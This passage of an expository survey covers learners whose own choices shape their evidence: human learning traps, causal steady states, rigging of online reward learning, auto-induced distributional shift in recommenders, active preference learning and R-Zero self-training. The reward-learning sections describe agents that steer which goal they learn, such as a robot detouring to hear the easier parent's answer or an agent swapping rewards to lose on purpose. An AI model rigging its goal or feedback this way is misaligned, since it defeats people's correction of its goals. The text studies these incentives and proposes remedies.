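| Balance a pole on a cart | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

Without the information-seeking part, the agent did worse than random on the first three problems. The goal was too far away for its plans to reach, so every plan looked equally good and the agent stayed near the start. On the fourth, random movement often swings the pole upright, so the agent found the goal without exploring. The car result is weak evidence because a car that reaches the goal can get stuck there, which helps even an agent that acts at random.

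This agent also needs a balance between its two parts. Nuijten and de Vries acknowledge that the strength of its preferences acts as an exploration weight. One setting worked for all four problems. They varied it on three of them, and settings down to a tenth as strong also worked. They expect the right setting to change on larger problems.

The agent's uncertainty covers only the last layer of each network. The earlier layers compute the features, which the formulas treat as fixed between rounds of training. In them, the expected information about what an action will do depends on which features the agent has already encountered, not on whether its predictions were right. Visiting a region therefore lowers its information value even if the model predicts badly there, much as a count-based bonus shrinks with each visit. Training can later change the features in response to the errors, but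 only as far as the network's form allows.

Nuijten and de Vries put walls close to the cart, and none of the methods they tried succeeded in any of six runs. Collisions made up 18 percent of the data but accounted for 62 percent of the error in the cart's predicted speed. The agent had plenty of evidence about the walls, but its model could represent only smooth motion, so it could not represent the cart's abrupt stop when it hit a wall.

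## Why people keep false beliefs that experience could correct

The simulated bacterium that only tumbled could not find out that running worked, because its model kept it from running. People can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose the first talk someone hears in a weekly lecture series is boring, although most of the talks are good. They stop going, so they never hear the talks that would change their mind. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The shared signal is the payoff the person expects, which they revise after each experience and use to decide whether to have another.

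The effect is much stronger for bad impressions than for good ones. If 80 percent of the talks are good and 100 newcomers attend one each, about 20 will hear a boring one. If they stay away, all 20 will still think the series is boring a year later. In a series where only 20 percent of the talks are good, about 20 of 100 newcomers will start with a good one, but they will come back, and about 16 of them will be bored the following week.

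Denrell and March use this to explain why people and organizations often seem averse to risk and change. A risky option is more likely to begin badly than a safe one with the same average, so a learner who repeats whatever has worked tends to drop the risky one, even with no dislike of risk. The more usual explanation is temperament or culture. Laboratory evidence for the effect is weaker than the argument might suggest. Rich and Gureckis (2015) note in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that experimenters have found it surprisingly hard to produce with a single uncertain option.

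### The beekeeping game

The boring first talk was bad luck. Rich and Gureckis showed that people can also keep false beliefs when outcomes don't depend on luck, if two features together determine whether something is harmful.

The 101 participants played beekeepers collecting honey. The bees had two or six legs, single or double wings, spots or stripes, and antennae or no antennae, which makes 16 varieties. For each participant, bees with one particular combination of two features, such as spots and antennae, were dangerous, so four of the 16 varieties were dangerous. Harvesting from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, harvesting from a dangerous one lost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive earned nothing. Each variety came up four times in 64 turns.

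One group had contingent feedback, so they found out what was in a hive only by harvesting from it. The other group had full feedback, so they also learned what they would have earned from each hive they avoided. In a later test without feedback, the first group made the right choice 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 81.5 percent for the second. The first group's mistakes tended to fit a one-feature rule, such as "avoid all spotted bees." Their choices agreed with such a rule 83 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the second group and 75 percent for someone who used the correct rule perfectly. The two groups' earnings in the test did not differ significantly, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested from nearly every hive.

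Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that stays stable despite extensive experience, and report that people robustly fall into the one they studied. According to Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, about 45 percent of participants in the 2018 research settled on a one-feature rule and only about 20 percent learned the correct rule. People using a one-feature rule were typically convinced they had mastered the game.

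### How attention and avoidance support each other

A participant who notices that the stings come from spotted bees may stop looking at antennae. Half of the spotted varieties are dangerous, and harvesting from a spotted hive loses 4 cents on average, so someone who groups the bees this way is right to avoid them all. But the friendly spotted bees, which would show that antennae matter, are in the hives that the participant now avoids. This is an extreme case of starvation. Every bee the participant still harvests from is friendly, so the rule never produces a visible error, and the participant has no reason to look at antennae again. The participant earns 16 cents for every 16 hives instead of 24.

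The warehouse learner had no record of shape. Here the participant can see the antennae, and they are missing from the partition only because the participant has stopped attending to them.

Rich and Gureckis separated the two causes with ALCOVE, a computer model of how people learn categories. It evaluates new items by their similarity to stored items and can learn how much weight to give each feature.

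| Does the model learn which features to attend to? | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only on items it approaches | Keeps avoiding some good items |
| Yes | On every item | Quickly reaches the best possible score |
| Yes | As much as in the first row, but on random items | No lasting bias |
| No | Only on items it approaches | Nearly the best score, but slower to learn to avoid bad items |
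| No | On every item | Does poorly, because it generalizes too far from the bad items |

The trap therefore occurs only when the learner attends selectively and its choices determine the feedback it gets. In the third row, the same amount of feedback spread over random items does no lasting harm, so the amount of feedback is not the problem. The simulations assume that a learner stores nothing about an item it avoids. Rich and Gureckis cite experiments suggesting that people may instead remember an avoided item as though the outcome they expected had happened, which would make the trap worse.

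The order of early experience also matters. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, using a simpler game with three features, a gain of 1 point and a loss of 3. In one version, participants first met dangerous bees when a single feature was enough to distinguish them from all the friendly bees seen so far. With contingent feedback, 43 percent of these participants ended up using a one-feature rule, compared with 21 percent of those who saw the bees in random order. With full feedback, the figure was below 10 percent whatever the order. Another order showed every kind of friendly bee before the first dangerous one. With contingent feedback, 29 percent of people who saw this order ended up using a one-feature rule, so it was no better than a random order at preventing the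 trap.

A trapped person can also miss a change in the world. *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the combination of features that marked a bee as dangerous changed partway through a game, for example from two legs with single wings to two legs with double wings. Someone who already avoided every two-legged bee would see no difference. Of 21 participants in this position, 19 kept their old rule to the end, and none reported noticing a change. Among people who had learned the correct rule from the same kind of feedback, 69 percent noticed. In a second experiment, participants were led to expect a change, but this did not reduce change blindness.

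### What helps people escape

More practice does very little to correct a false belief. Budiono and colleagues gave participants who had settled on a wrong rule another 64 turns on their own, and in two of the three experiments none of them found the correct rule.

Rich and Gureckis proposed two ways to spread a learner's attention more widely. One was to give each bee distinctive features, so that people would treat it more as an individual. The other was to hide a randomly chosen feature on a quarter of the turns. In simulations as short as the real game, distinctive features helped only slightly and hiding features did harm. With five times as many turns, both improved the scores, and distinctive features brought them close to the level reached with full feedback. But in the 2018 experiments, human participants fell into the trap despite various interventions that should have reduced it.

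Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, replaced the bees with wooden blocks. Some blocks activated a machine and earned a reward, while others brought a penalty. Children aged four to seven tried more of the blocks than adults did and learned the two-feature rule better.

Liquin and Gopnik's results suggest that the children differed from the adults in their willingness to take a risk rather than in the conclusions they drew from the same evidence. Both groups predicted that a block would cause a loss if it resembled an earlier one that had, but children were more likely to try it anyway. In another study, children learned like adults when given the kind of evidence adults usually collect, and adults learned like children when given the kind children collect. The adults could evidently learn the rule from suitable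 evidence.

Their caution may be reasonable. In the original beekeeping game, someone who avoids all spotted bees could test each of the eight spotted varieties once, at a net cost of 32 cents. The correct rule earns 8 cents more per 16 hives, so recovering that cost would take another 64 hives, the length of the whole game. A few well-chosen tests would cost less, but a trapped player does not know which ones to choose. Exploration also made the children less efficient than adults at collecting rewards, even after they had learned more.

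Another person's choices can supply some of the missing evidence. But in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025), most trapped learners stayed trapped even after watching a partner who used the correct rule. Across five experiments, their main difficulty was working out the partner's rule from the partner's choices.

The 2024 paper shows how large this difficulty is. Trapped players saw whether a partner, actually a computer program, approached or avoided each bee, but not what happened next. In a later experiment, trapped players also read a description of the partner's rule. The table shows the share of each group, 24 to 32 people, who then learned the correct rule.

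| | Partner used the correct rule | Partner used the other one-feature rule |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the partner's choices | About a third | Under 10% |
| Also read the partner's rule | 80% | Over 30% |

The second column is lower even though those partners were informative. If a player avoids all spotted bees and the partner avoids all bees with antennae, the partner will harvest from spotted bees without antennae, which are the friendly ones the player is missing. But the partner also avoids striped bees with antennae, which the player knows are friendly, so the partner may seem incompetent. Over 15 percent of the players who read the other one-feature rule adopted it, which put them in a different trap.

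### Errors that survive free information

Bordalo (2025), in *Discussion of “Limits of Learning”*, argues that people often don't use freely available information, so a lack of data doesn't fully explain why false beliefs persist, even though full feedback helps in the beekeeping game. In one experiment that Bordalo describes, participants knew that a disease was rare and that a test for it was accurate. In each round they saw a test result, predicted whether the disease was present and then learned the truth. They kept neglecting the disease's rarity for up to 200 rounds. Participants who weren't given these statistics formed more accurate beliefs, possibly because they paid more attention to the feedback.

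In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) offer a theory of such cases. They assume that a person can see how every option would have turned out and can look up any past record that seems useful. The only obstacle is that the person's theory of the world, π, determines what seems useful. The person attends to enough information to make the decisions that would be best if π were true, and typically to nothing more.

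The person gives up π on noticing data that some convincing alternative explains far better. In most of the analysis, this alternative is the correct theory, λ. An error is "attentionally stable" if there is some way of attending, adequate by the standards of π, for which the ratio

*P*(what the person notices | π) ÷ *P*(what the person notices | λ)

does not shrink to zero as experience accumulates. Data that the person never notices do not enter the ratio, however badly they fit π.

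The main example is a patient who takes medicine for colds. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 percent of colds clear up within five days with or without the medicine. The patient is certain that only 20 percent of untreated colds clear up that fast, and thinks the figure for treated colds is equally likely to be 20, 40 or 60 percent. The patient therefore keeps track only of treated colds, finds that about 60 percent clear up quickly, and concludes that the medicine triples the chance of a quick recovery. The error is stable because the patient's theory, π, gave the true figure for treated colds a one-third chance, so these records are always at least a third as likely under π as under the alternative, λ.

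The patient could discover the error by counting how many untreated colds clear up quickly. If six out of ten did, that result would be about 46 times as likely under λ as under π, and 12 out of 20 would be about 2,000 times as likely. But the patient is already sure of the answer and sees no point in counting.

Sometimes the data people already consider relevant are enough to reveal their mistake, which Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call "incidental learning." A patient who was unsure about recovery without medicine would monitor both treated and untreated colds and discover the truth, so a person can be better off knowing less initially. This fits the disease experiment, where participants without statistics did better. Someone who believes in a miracle cure for baldness expects to need shampoo once it works, and will eventually be surprised to be still buying the cure instead. A shop owner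 who tracks profits will probably notice a wrong estimate of sales at the current price. Nothing the owner sees will contradict a wrong estimate of sales at another price, even though that mistake may cost more.

The theory also predicts which faulty partitions will last. A warehouse worker who wrongly believes that shape matters for blue objects will record their shapes and find that squares and circles give the same results. A worker who wrongly believes that shape is irrelevant for red objects has no reason to record it. People therefore tend to correct categories that are too fine and keep those that are too coarse.

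These results depend on the assumption that the person gives the truth zero probability. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues concede that a person who gave the correct theory even a tiny probability would eventually notice the error. They defend the assumption by pairing it with an equally extreme one that works in the opposite direction, that people pay full attention to anything they think might ever be useful. In practice, paying attention takes effort, so a person who considers an alternative very unlikely may also ignore the evidence for it.

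### Beliefs that nothing disturbs

The patient's theory affects what the patient notices, and it can also affect what happens. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent that acts on its beliefs about cause and effect. The agent gives a probability to each possible causal model, which is a set of equations describing how some variables depend on others. It takes the action with the highest expected value, including the value of anything it expects to learn, and then updates its beliefs.

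The agent is in a steady state when its action is the best one according to its current beliefs and the results of that action leave those beliefs unchanged. It will then take the same action again, with the same result.

Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as both the tribe's model and the correct model predict for days with the ritual. The two models disagree only about what would happen on a day without the ritual, and the tribe never skips a day.

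The colonial governor who offered a reward for dead cobras also had a wrong model, which left out the possibility that people would breed them. But acting on it exposed the error, because the governor expected fewer snakes, got more, and had to find another explanation. Whether an agent discovers its error thus depends on whether the wrong and right models predict different results for the action the agent chooses using the wrong one, not on how wrong that model is.

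Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent always reaches a steady state if chance plays no part in the outcomes and the true model is among those the agent could come to believe, though its beliefs in that state may be false. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent may never settle. Suppose two options each pay off half the time, but the agent believes that one pays off 75 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, without knowing which is which. Whichever option it tries will pay off about half the time, which the agent takes as evidence that the other is the better one. Each win and loss together multiply the odds that the current option is the better one by 0.75. The agent eventually switches, has the same experience with the other option, and keeps switching forever.

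All these agents are certain that the truth is among the models they currently consider possible, even if earlier surprises have already forced them to abandon a model. Halpern and colleagues therefore add an agent with "introspective unawareness," which suspects that it is missing something but can't say what. For such an agent, the value of an action *a* has the form

*V*\*(*a*) = ξ(*a*) × *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × *V*(*a*)

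Here ξ(*a*) is the agent's estimate of the chance that action *a* will produce something the agent cannot explain, and *v*\* is its guess at the value of such a discovery. *V*(*a*) is the value of the action, including its later consequences, if no such discovery occurs.

In the ritual example, the tribe values a day with the ritual at 9 and expects a day without it to be worth 0. If each day counts 90 percent as much as the day before, performing the ritual forever is worth 90. Skipping one day and then resuming is worth 81, so a tribe with no doubts never skips. Now suppose the tribe sees a 10 percent chance that skipping would produce something inexplicable, and no such chance from the ritual. Skipping a day is then worthwhile if *v*\* is above 171, or above 99 if the chance is 50 percent.

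With the formula, an agent can assign value to an experiment even if its own model rules out the result that would be informative. Expected information gain gives such an experiment no value, because a tribe that is certain of its model expects to learn nothing by skipping a day. But the agent has to supply ξ and *v*\* without being able to describe what it might discover, and the theory gives no method for choosing either number.

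Halpern and colleagues also point out that unknown outcomes become attractive only when the known options offer little. A beekeeper who collects honey every day without a sting already has a good option. An agent can even reach an "introspective steady state," in which it still suspects that it is missing something, but its usual action remains the best available and the results never change how likely it thinks a surprise is.

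## Learning a goal while acting on it

The beekeepers knew their goal because the game specified the penalty for a sting. Designers of AI systems often can't specify a goal that exactly, so they may have an agent learn its reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, from what people show or tell it. If the agent acts while it is still learning, it uses its current estimate of the reward to choose actions, and those actions affect the feedback it uses to revise the estimate.

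*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent that learns its goal while acting on it can have a reason to steer what it learns. The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor." Because the banker's standard of success is easier to satisfy, a child who adopts it will score 10, while one who adopts the doctor's will score 1.

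Now suppose that asking the mother costs one point by either standard.

| | Score by the banker's standard | Score by the doctor's standard | Standard the child adopts | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both standards. A child who wants the highest final score will still ask the mother, because 9 is more than 1.

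### Riggable and influenceable learning

Let *h* be the full history of an agent's actions and observations. A learning process ρ gives each reward function *R* a probability *P*(*R* | *h*, ρ) once the history is complete. If the agent maximizes the reward it expects to have learned by the end, the value of a policy π is

*V*(π) = Σₕ *P*(*h* | π) Σ_R *P*(*R* | *h*, ρ) *R*(*h*)

The policy affects the history, which appears twice in the inner sum. The history determines both which *R* is used and the score *R*(*h*). The agent can therefore increase *V* by doing better at a given goal or by making an easier goal more likely, and both count equally in the formula.

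A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. Armstrong and colleagues call the process unriggable if, from every point in the history, the quantity

Σₕ *P*(*h* | π) Σ_R *P*(*R* | *h*, ρ) *R*

is the same for every policy π. This expression leaves out the score, so it measures only what the agent learns to want.

A stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. This requires a fixed rule η that links each possible environment μ to reward functions, such that

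*P*(*R* | *h*, ρ) = Σ_μ *P*(*R* | η, μ) *P*(*μ* | *h*)

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment determines which goal is right and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. Otherwise, the process is influenceable.

The child's learning process can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
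|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin flip | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

With separate coin flips, each career has a 50 percent chance whichever parent the child chooses, so the child can't make either career more likely. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career, rather than any fact about the world.

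Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the coin flips show that an unriggable process can be influenceable. However, Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same average reward function as some uninfluenceable one over a larger set of environments. An agent can still manipulate a process that is unriggable but influenceable. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards for the two sides, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50 percent chance, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

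### Why this is different from a blind spot

Armstrong and colleagues also trained a simulated robot on a small grid, with money one step north of it and a stethoscope one step south. The robot lost 0.1 points for each move. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

In one version, the robot knew that the mother would say "banker." Going straight to the money would have earned it 9.9 points, but it walked to the mother first and earned 9.5, because its learning process would set banking as the goal only after it heard her answer. In another version, both parents would say "doctor." The robot took the money without asking either of them. Without an answer, its learning process gave each career a 50 percent chance, so the robot counted this as 4.9 points. By the correct standard, it scored −0.1 and would have scored 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope.

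The commuter missed the effect of school terms because the notebook had no place to record it, and gained nothing from missing it. The robot had a complete model of its surroundings and could predict both parents' answers, so the expected information gain from asking was zero. It still made a detour to hear one answer and avoided the other. A better model of the world can help a learner with a blind spot, but it helps a rigging agent control which answer it hears.

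Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the goal by what *would* have happened under a fixed policy. Suppose an agent must maximize whatever reward function is written in an envelope an hour from now, and can write that function itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with it. On the grid, the robot went straight to the money when its goal was defined as what the mother would say if asked.

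The remedy requires designers to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent." Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback, since a main reason for involving people is to let them correct a badly specified goal.

### Incentives that appear during training

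The child and the robot work out which lesson would help most. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that do no such planning. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a learner's data caused by its own behavior. For example, a news recommender could improve its accuracy by predicting readers better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. An incentive to cause such a shift is "present" if the shift would improve performance. It is "hidden" if the learner would not learn to exploit it even with ample capacity and training, and "revealed" if it would.

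In one of two simple tests, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both have an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will not vary in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes the next round easier.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

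| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, and the designers want the agent to consider only that round. Over many rounds, though, always cooperating earns 0 per round and always defecting earns −0.5.

Learners passed both tests when Krueger and colleagues trained them in the ordinary way. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward did not change, but this outer loop ranked learners on results that their earlier actions had helped produce, so it favored those that had cooperated by giving something up earlier. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. A different outer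 loop, which maximized total reward over several rounds, also produced cooperation.

One agent failed without any outer loop, mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. It kept an average of the rewards that had followed each action, and could not observe its own previous move. If that move were random, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent usually repeated itself, so most of its data on each action came from rounds that followed the same action, and the two averages could end up about equal. Krueger and colleagues had to arrange the starting conditions to produce this failure. It is more like the commuter's mistake than the child's, because the agent does not record its previous move, which affects the outcome.

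To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited the next learner to arrive. This "context swapping" brought failures close to the ordinary level in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20 percent with ten learners and replacement after every round.

In a simulation of a news service, showing people an article always increased their interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce this change, perhaps because the copies diverged and required different behavior. Since the simulation assumes that recommendations change readers, it can show only that a training method may amplify the effect, not how large the effect is in real services.

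### Letting the reward model choose the questions

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a program that scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard formula for the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

*P*(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

where *r* is the score. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Since people's choices are expensive to collect, the reward model's own uncertainty is an obvious way to pick the pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative, and gives a guarantee on the number of labels needed that depends on the difficulty of the problem.

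In practice, selecting by uncertainty has not clearly beaten random selection. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt. A reward model picked two answers, another language model judged which was better, and the researchers updated the reward model before the next batch. They then used each finished dataset to train a language model and a separate reward model.

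| How the reward model picked the pair | Language model's average gain on four benchmarks | New reward model's gain on its benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain about which is better | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the middle column and 0.02 in the last as significant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random for the language model, and its advantage for the reward model fell just short of significance. The rule in the last row also uses uncertainty, but it selects pairs in which one answer might be much better than the other. They suggest that such pairs give a clearer training signal than two similarly strong answers. A pair can therefore be informative about the reward but poor for training the language model.

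*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method used the language model's own probabilities to select the prompts it was least sure about, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implied reward. This gave no consistent improvement over random selection and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With one judge, that model's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of about 10 points under random selection but stayed level under active selection. The study tested only one selection method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. All the candidate answers came from the model being trained, so they may have had fewer large gaps in quality than answers from 30 models would.

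A reward model influences its own data even without an explicit rule for choosing questions, because it trains the language model whose answers people compare next. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this loop with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimization, where the language model gets high scores without giving better answers, shrank over the rounds but did not disappear. Most methods gained little after the third round, and the best results came from retraining on the comparisons from all rounds.

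This loop can correct some of its own mistakes. If the reward model overrates a kind of answer, the language model produces more of it, and the next comparisons reveal the error. An underrated kind becomes rare and gets few comparisons, so its error is more likely to persist. Older comparisons may help because they include answers the current language model no longer gives.

### When the reward model lacks a feature

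Suppose people with low incomes always prefer answer A, people with high incomes always prefer B, and half the judges belong to each group. A reward model that doesn't record income will give A and B the same score. A rule that selects near-ties may keep choosing this pair, much as a curious agent keeps returning to a noisy television. A rule based on uncertainty about the scores will eventually stop choosing it, because the scores will no longer be uncertain. Neither rule reveals that there are two groups. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such an unrecorded variable "hidden context" and argues that preference learning nearly always involves some, because it pools choices from many people.

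Measuring disagreement among several reward models does not solve this problem. Five models that all overrate an answer by two points agree perfectly, while five with errors of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 disagree even though their average is correct. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that disagreement cannot identify a shared error without an outside reference or further assumptions. Melikidze and colleagues estimated uncertainty with small networks built on one shared, frozen network, so any distinction missing from the shared network would be missing from all of them.

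In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues simulated people making moral choices, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, and withheld from the learner some of the features those people used. As more features were withheld, the preferences learned after 30 questions became less accurate, and active selection of questions had a smaller advantage over random selection. When the simulated people instead followed if-then rules that the learner's linear model could not express, active selection sometimes did worse than random selection.

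Better questions can help if the learner knows where its information is unreliable. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyzes feedback that is biased on a hidden subset of cases. It proves a limit on what a learner can achieve with a fixed number of questions, even if the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. The limit no longer applies if the learner can direct questions to the biased cases.

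In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give a robot this kind of guidance. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close the mug gets to people. The robot forms a misleading belief about how much that distance matters, which questions chosen for information gain must first correct. Merker and colleagues use patterns in the demonstrations to detect badly taught features like this one, and reset the robot's belief about them to "unknown." In simulation, this improved the robot's performance by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, compared with standard active learning. In a study with 12 people, the reset also helped, as did telling people which feature to consider. In that study, however, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of badly taught features.

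The reset makes the robot uncertain where it previously held a false belief, so an uncertainty signal can find what the robot doesn't know. This works only for features already on the robot's list.

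## Language models that write and grade their own training questions

In preference learning, a person or another model still judges the answers. Some researchers have removed that feedback too. Their language models write practice questions, answer each one several times, and train on the most common answer as if it were correct. That answer is called a pseudo-label.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025; published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026) gives two reasons for having language models write and grade their own training questions. Questions and answers written by people are expensive, and people may not be able to write them for systems that surpass human intelligence. The system is an unusually clear example of a shared signal because a single statistic both updates the model and chooses its data.

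### How R-Zero works

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same language model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems and the Solver answers them. Both copies learned from human text before the experiment, but from then on they see no question or answer written by a person. Each round has four steps:

1. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. Training rewards the Challenger when about half of the ten answers agree.
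2. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 new questions. The Solver answers each of these ten times too, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. R-Zero keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
4. The Solver trains on the kept questions. An answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.

The statistic behind all four steps is *p̂*, the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The Challenger's reward for a question is

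1 − 2|*p̂* − ½|

minus a penalty if other questions in the same batch have similar wording. Before the penalty, a question earns 1 if five answers match, 0.6 if three or seven do, and 0 if all ten do.

The acquisition rule uses *p̂* to decide which questions the Challenger learns to write and which the Solver sees. The update rule trains the Solver toward the answer counted in *p̂*. Both rules depend on how much the Solver's answers agree with each other.

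### Agreement is not accuracy

Huang and colleagues call *p̂* the Solver's "empirical accuracy," but they calculate it without using the correct answer.

| The Solver's ten answers | *p̂* | Challenger's reward | Effect on the Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 six times, 18 four times | 0.6 | 0.8 | Trains toward 12 |
| 18 six times, 12 four times | 0.6 | 0.8 | Trains toward 18 |
| 18 ten times | 1 | 0 | Never trains on the question |

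R-Zero cannot distinguish the first two rows, and in the second, training makes the Solver less likely to give the correct answer, 12. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the group average and makes above-average answers more likely. If the Solver gives five new answers, three of them 18 and two of them 12, each 18 scores +0.82 and each 12 scores −1.22.

In the third row, the Solver is wrong every time, and R-Zero discards the question as too easy. The same failure occurred on Dasgupta's line, where the learner requested no labels from the overlooked group because its confidence there was already high.

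Questions near an even split also have the least reliable labels. If the Solver gives the correct answer 55 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, the most common of ten answers will be correct only about 62 percent of the time, with ties broken at random. If the Solver is right 80 percent of the time, that rises to 98 percent, but R-Zero would discard about two-thirds of such questions.

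An ambiguous question can also earn the full reward. If it has two reasonable readings, the answers may split evenly no matter how good the Solver is, much as a noisy television keeps a curious agent's prediction error high. Huang and colleagues filter out questions with very low agreement, which they say is often a sign of a badly posed question, but a question with two readings would pass this filter.

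A response's grade also depends partly on chance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, took one correct and one incorrect response to the same problem and graded each within 100 freshly drawn groups. Under majority voting and three related methods, training would have reinforced the same response in some groups and suppressed it in others. Their remedy averages the reward over many possible groups, which makes the grade depend less on chance, but the grade still measures agreement.

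Huang and colleagues justify their reward by showing mathematically that the distance between the current Solver and the best possible one is at least proportional to *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which is largest when *p̂* is one half. But this result uses R-Zero's own reward, so "best" means best at matching the pseudo-label. The bound shows that the Solver has something to learn from a question, whether or not the label is right.

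### Gains, then a decline

Huang and colleagues audited the Solver on seven held-out mathematics benchmarks. They also used two outside models, GPT-4o and Gemini, to check the pseudo-labels.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, 0.6B model | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| Average score, 1.7B model | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
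| Average score, 4B model | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |
| Correct pseudo-labels, 4B model (GPT-4o) | | 79% | 69% | 63% | |
| Correct pseudo-labels, 4B model (Gemini) | | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |

The 4B model gained 6.49 points in three rounds and lost 2.55 in the fourth. The smaller models peaked earlier, though all three finished well above where they started. The two outside models gave different estimates of how many labels were correct, but both estimates fell steeply. The Solver's own statistic, *p̂*, could not have shown this fall, because the filter keeps it between 0.3 and 0.7 in every round.

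Self-agreement evidently also contains information about which questions are worth asking. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter, the 4B model's average fell from 49.07 to 47.35 in mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 on general-reasoning benchmarks. When they left the Challenger untrained, so that its questions no longer followed the Solver's uncertainty, the mathematics average was 45.01. A 4B model that went through R-Zero before training on human-labeled problems also scored up to 2.35 points higher than one trained on those problems alone.

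Using separate models to write and answer the questions also helped. When a single model did both, its score peaked at 47.31 after the first round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth. By then, only about a third of its labels were correct when checked with Gemini. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### A penalty for repeated wording

The Challenger could earn a high reward by writing the same good question repeatedly, so R-Zero penalizes repetition. It groups the questions in each batch by BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share. Each question's reward is then reduced by its group's share of the batch. If 32 of 128 questions have similar wording, each of the 32 loses 0.25.

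Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that this penalty fell over the course of training while actual repetition rose. They call the problem a "diversity illusion," and it has two causes. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the Challenger can return to old questions in a later round at no cost. It also compares wording instead of the skill a question requires. For example:

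- A farm has chickens and rabbits, with 35 heads and 94 legs. How many rabbits are there?
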